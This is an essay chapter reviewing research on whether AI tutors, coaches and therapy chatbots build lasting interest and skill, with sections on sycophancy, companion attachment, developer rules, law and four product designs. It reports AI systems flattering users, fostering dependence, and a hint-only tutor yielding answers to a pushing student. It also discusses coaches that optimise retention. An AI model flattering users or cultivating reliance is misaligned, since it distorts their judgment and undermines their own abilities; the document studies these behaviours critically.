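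## Do AI tutors and coaches pass these tests?

A streaming service can offer a bored listener another symphony or stop recommending symphonies. An AI tutor or coach can ask her why she is bored, argue with her and encourage her to try again, as a teacher would. Most of these products run on large language models, which learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. Researchers have often tested how these products affect exam results, but few trials measure whether people want to continue with a subject after they stop using the software, and most of those trials are small or short.

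### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

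During practice, students using GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

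PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, and that it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that would only give students less reason to check the answers. GPT Base probably didn't create their wish to finish the worksheet quickly, but it made doing so much easier. The hint-giving tutor avoided the harm to learning, but it left students no better at maths than a textbook did.

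A trial at Harvard had a better result. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues studied 194 students in a physics course. One week, half the students studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half worked through problems together in class. The next week they swapped. Students averaged 4.4 on a test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and they learned about twice as much with the tutor. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated. The American broadcaster KQED reports that the tutor's instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

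These results, published in full in 2025, are encouraging, but each student had only one AI lesson. The lessons took place in 2023, when talking to such software was still a novelty, and the people who had built the tutor also taught the course. Feeling motivated at the end of an evening is what Hidi and Renninger would call situational interest. Nobody checked whether the students read more physics afterwards.

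### Does the interest last?

Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed 23 third-graders, who are usually eight or nine years old, for a semester at a school serving poorer families. They used a maths platform with games and problems that adapted to each child. Their interest in maths rose in the first month, but the rise did not last until the end of the semester, particularly among children who had started with little interest. The children's scores improved a good deal. The study had no comparison class, so Lee can't say how much of either change the software caused, but a temporary rise in interest is what one would expect if the children were responding to its novelty.

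Trials with older students have had mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about a new topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use ordinary ChatGPT without safeguards. These students enjoyed the task 13 per cent more and scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and 0.27 higher about a week later. Only 16 per cent had used AI to draft text, while 44 per cent had used it to explain difficult ideas. However, more of them broke the rules during the test, which is an unwelcome change in their inclinations.

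Another trial, with 117 people, found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge or intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Fan (2026) describes it in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review that is mostly about skill because most of the trials measured skill. So AI can make an hour of study more pleasant, but there is little evidence yet that it gives anyone a lasting taste for a subject.

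### When the help stops

The evidence about persistence is better. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid 1,222 people to solve problems online in three experiments. During the first part, some could ask for help from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which had the solutions ready. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

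| Problems (people analysed) | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who couldn't solve three early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing people beforehand. People who had used AI still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

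In that experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gap.

Skipping a fraction problem in an online study is a rough sign of what someone wants. Some people may just have been annoyed that the help was gone, and Liu and colleagues did not test anyone the next day. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to find ordinary effort slow and lose the chance to discover what they can do alone. If so, heavy users may be depleting the capital that makes solving problems rewarding, as in Stigler and Becker's harmful addictions.

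Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study in a real course, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. They randomly gave some students earlier access to a chatbot and a program that commented on proofs the students had already written. Students with earlier access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but there was no significant difference on the next exam.

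Once everyone had access, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. Chen and colleagues found no such link for the program that required an attempt first. Students with less confidence in their maths used the chatbot more. The analysis controlled for earlier scores and confidence, but students may still have asked for more help because they were struggling.

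This chatbot, like GPT Tutor, had instructions to give hints and avoid complete solutions. When one student answered its questions with "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", it gave away more of the proof each time. A tutor instructed to give hints can therefore end up giving answers if the student keeps pushing.

Outside experiments, students may already be studying less. Fan describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI can solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, and better on unsupervised ones. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from a commercial platform over eleven quarters, by comparing problems that AI can and can't easily solve. The gap between supervised and unsupervised results is hard to explain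 without AI, though this evidence isn't experimental.

### Coaches and therapy chatbots

Coaching software usually starts from a goal the client chose. The business researcher Nicky Terblanche and colleagues tested a simple chatbot coach in a randomised trial with about 170 people. Those who used it made more progress towards their goals, but their well-being, resilience and stress did not improve significantly. In a 2022 paper, they compared two ten-month trials and found that the chatbot helped people reach their goals about as well as human coaches did. The trials didn't test whether the coach had changed which goals people wanted.

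AI coaches can also improve a skill that people might care about. Fan describes a 2026 trial of 968 people in which those who practised responding to others with empathy, while AI assessed and guided them, improved by almost a full standard deviation. But a person may learn to sound more caring without caring more, and researchers face the same problem when a teacher reports that Ruth now shares her sweets.

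*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* argues that an AI mentor can help disadvantaged students manage their own studying if its rules forbid it to do the work for them. That fits the evidence from tutors, though a mentor with those rules might still do the work if a student keeps insisting.

Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent among those with anxiety, both significantly more than on the waiting list. Users spent about six hours in total with the chatbot and felt about as close to it as patients usually feel to a human therapist.

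The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having something to talk to. Researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which a cheap app might not do. But the patients knew what they had signed up for, and relieving depression usually helps people do things they already wanted to do. Judged by these tests, Therabot as used in this trial is no harder to defend than exposure therapy. Its closeness to users is a strength in a four-week trial but could become a problem in a product sold by monthly subscription.

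### Flattery and borrowed judgment

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

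This is bad news for companies that train models on users' ratings, and it is another reason to distrust approval. People do say they want the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that 1,500 people from 75 countries would give an AI model, and 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Presumably many of them would also enjoy flattery, such as being told that a family quarrel was someone else's fault.

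Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In roughly one in 2,100, or nearly 500 per million, they saw a severe risk that a user's value judgments would stop being her own, for instance because she let Claude decide whether her partner was a bad person. Users rated conversations with such risks more highly than others, but they gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted on a judgment that wasn't their own. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the figure is only a rough estimate because software sorted the conversations.

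People can also come to want an AI companion more without getting more out of it. In an experiment with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how relationship-seeking the AI models were. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment. After a month, people showed signs of still wanting the AI's company, although it had brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

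### What developers promise

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints before it explains. Google added a similar feature to Gemini the following month, and Anthropic has one for Claude. Students can turn ChatGPT's study mode off whenever they like, so it mostly helps those who want to learn rather than just finish the worksheet.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants the model to behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude should just write code for someone who asks for it, since she may not want to learn programming, but it should act differently if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to Strudler's question about whether an influence would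 persist once the person knew about it.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to flatter users or pursue an agenda of their own. An October 2025 version added that models should avoid encouraging emotional reliance on the AI or isolation from other people.

These are good rules, but they describe what companies aim for when they train a model, and the study of Claude's conversations shows that a model can fall short. "Endorse on reflection" also leaves the model to guess what a user would think after more reflection. It would be safer to ask her. A tutor could ask in the first lesson whether a student wants to learn the method or only needs the result, and ask again every few weeks.

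### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that distort people's behaviour, with similar harm, by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Schools may not use AI to infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so an AI tutor in a school can't monitor a child's face for boredom.

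The ban requires significant harm, so it is much narrower than the tests philosophers have proposed. An AI companion that secretly manipulated someone into loving jazz would wrong her, as the cult wronged Elsa, but it might well be legal. A prosecutor would also have to show that the technique changed her decision, which is difficult when people's answers vary anyway.

Some American states regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs over many conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required them to remind users at the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human. New York also requires companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide and requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three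 hours, to take a break. Legislators removed a limit on unpredictable rewards, which keep gamblers at slot machines, from an earlier draft. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 unless a licensed professional provides it. A company might try to avoid that law by calling its product a wellness coach.

These rules mostly cover emergencies and honesty about what the user is talking to. They do much less to help users leave. A lonely man who is reminded every three hours that he is talking to an AI already knows this, and he can continue with one tap.

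### Four designs

The tests can be applied to four typical products: a tutor that gives plenty of help early on and less as the student improves, a chatbot that hands over answers, a wellness coach whose company earns more the longer clients stay, and a reading coach that Ruth's parents give her when she is nine.

| Design | Consent | Honesty | Exit | Wider capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that fades its help | Passes if the student signed up to learn; a school may have decided for her | Passes if it tells her that it will hold back and why | Passes, since she needs it less each month | Probably passes, though hint-giving tutors have sometimes only matched a textbook |
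| Chatbot that hands over answers | Passes, since the user asks each time | Doubtful, because users overestimate what they have learned | Free to leave, but working alone may come to feel harder | Fails if it replaces practice; may pass if she uses it for explanations |
| Wellness coach paid by retention | Partial: the client agreed to coaching and not to becoming attached | Fails unless the company explains how it makes money | Weak, because the company loses money when he leaves | May pass at first, but the company has no reason to help him stop needing it |
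| Reading coach for a nine-year-old | She can't give it; her parents decide | Passes if it never pretends to be a friend or a person | Depends on whether adults let her put it down | Passes, if she learns to read well |

The chatbot that hands over answers passes the consent test but may fail the capability test, while the reading coach does the reverse. For an adult, consent seems like the right test to follow. A man who wants a letter to his landlord and doesn't care about writing better letters loses little by asking a chatbot for one. For Ruth, capability has to count for more, as it did when her parents taught her to share. American companies need a parent's permission to collect data from children under 13, but that permission doesn't justify changing what a child enjoys. Ruth's parents need to be able to say what reading will do for her.

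The exit and capability tests conflict when a tutor gradually withdraws its help. Suppose a student turns on study mode on Sunday because she wants to understand fractions, but on Tuesday night she is tired and demands the answer. If the tutor gives in, it works like GPT Base. If it refuses and she can't switch it off, it overrides what she wants now. A reasonable compromise is to let her lock study mode on for a fixed time, with a way out that takes a few minutes. This respects both her wish to learn and her right to change her mind, and is similar to paying for a term of violin lessons in advance.

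Tutors can also withhold too much help. In a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan reviews, students who got direct feedback on their work had about three times the odds of revising it as students who got only questions to reflect on. Beginners often can't use a question that an expert would find helpful. A tutor that gradually withdraws its help therefore has to start by giving a lot, and its designers should test how quickly to withdraw it by checking how students do without it.

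None of the four tests quite captures why the wellness coach fails, which is that the company can earn more by keeping a client than by helping him. Suppose it charges £10 a month. A coach that gets a client sleeping properly within two months earns £20, and one that keeps him chatting for a year earns £120. If the company trains the coach on retention, the coach may learn to make conversations about his insomnia enjoyable instead of helping him sleep. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as nobody told the imaginary system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The company could instead charge a fixed fee for a course, like a therapist who plans ten sessions. It could also charge for results, but then it would have a reason to steer clients towards easy goals.

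The reading coach is the most promising of the four and the easiest to get wrong. If it offers Ruth prizes, it should stop once she reads by choice, given what happened with the felt-tip pens. It will be more patient than her parents and will know which stories hold her attention. A company could use these advantages to widen her reading or to make her prefer talking to the coach over reading a book. Her parents can find out which by putting the coach away for a month and seeing whether she still reads.
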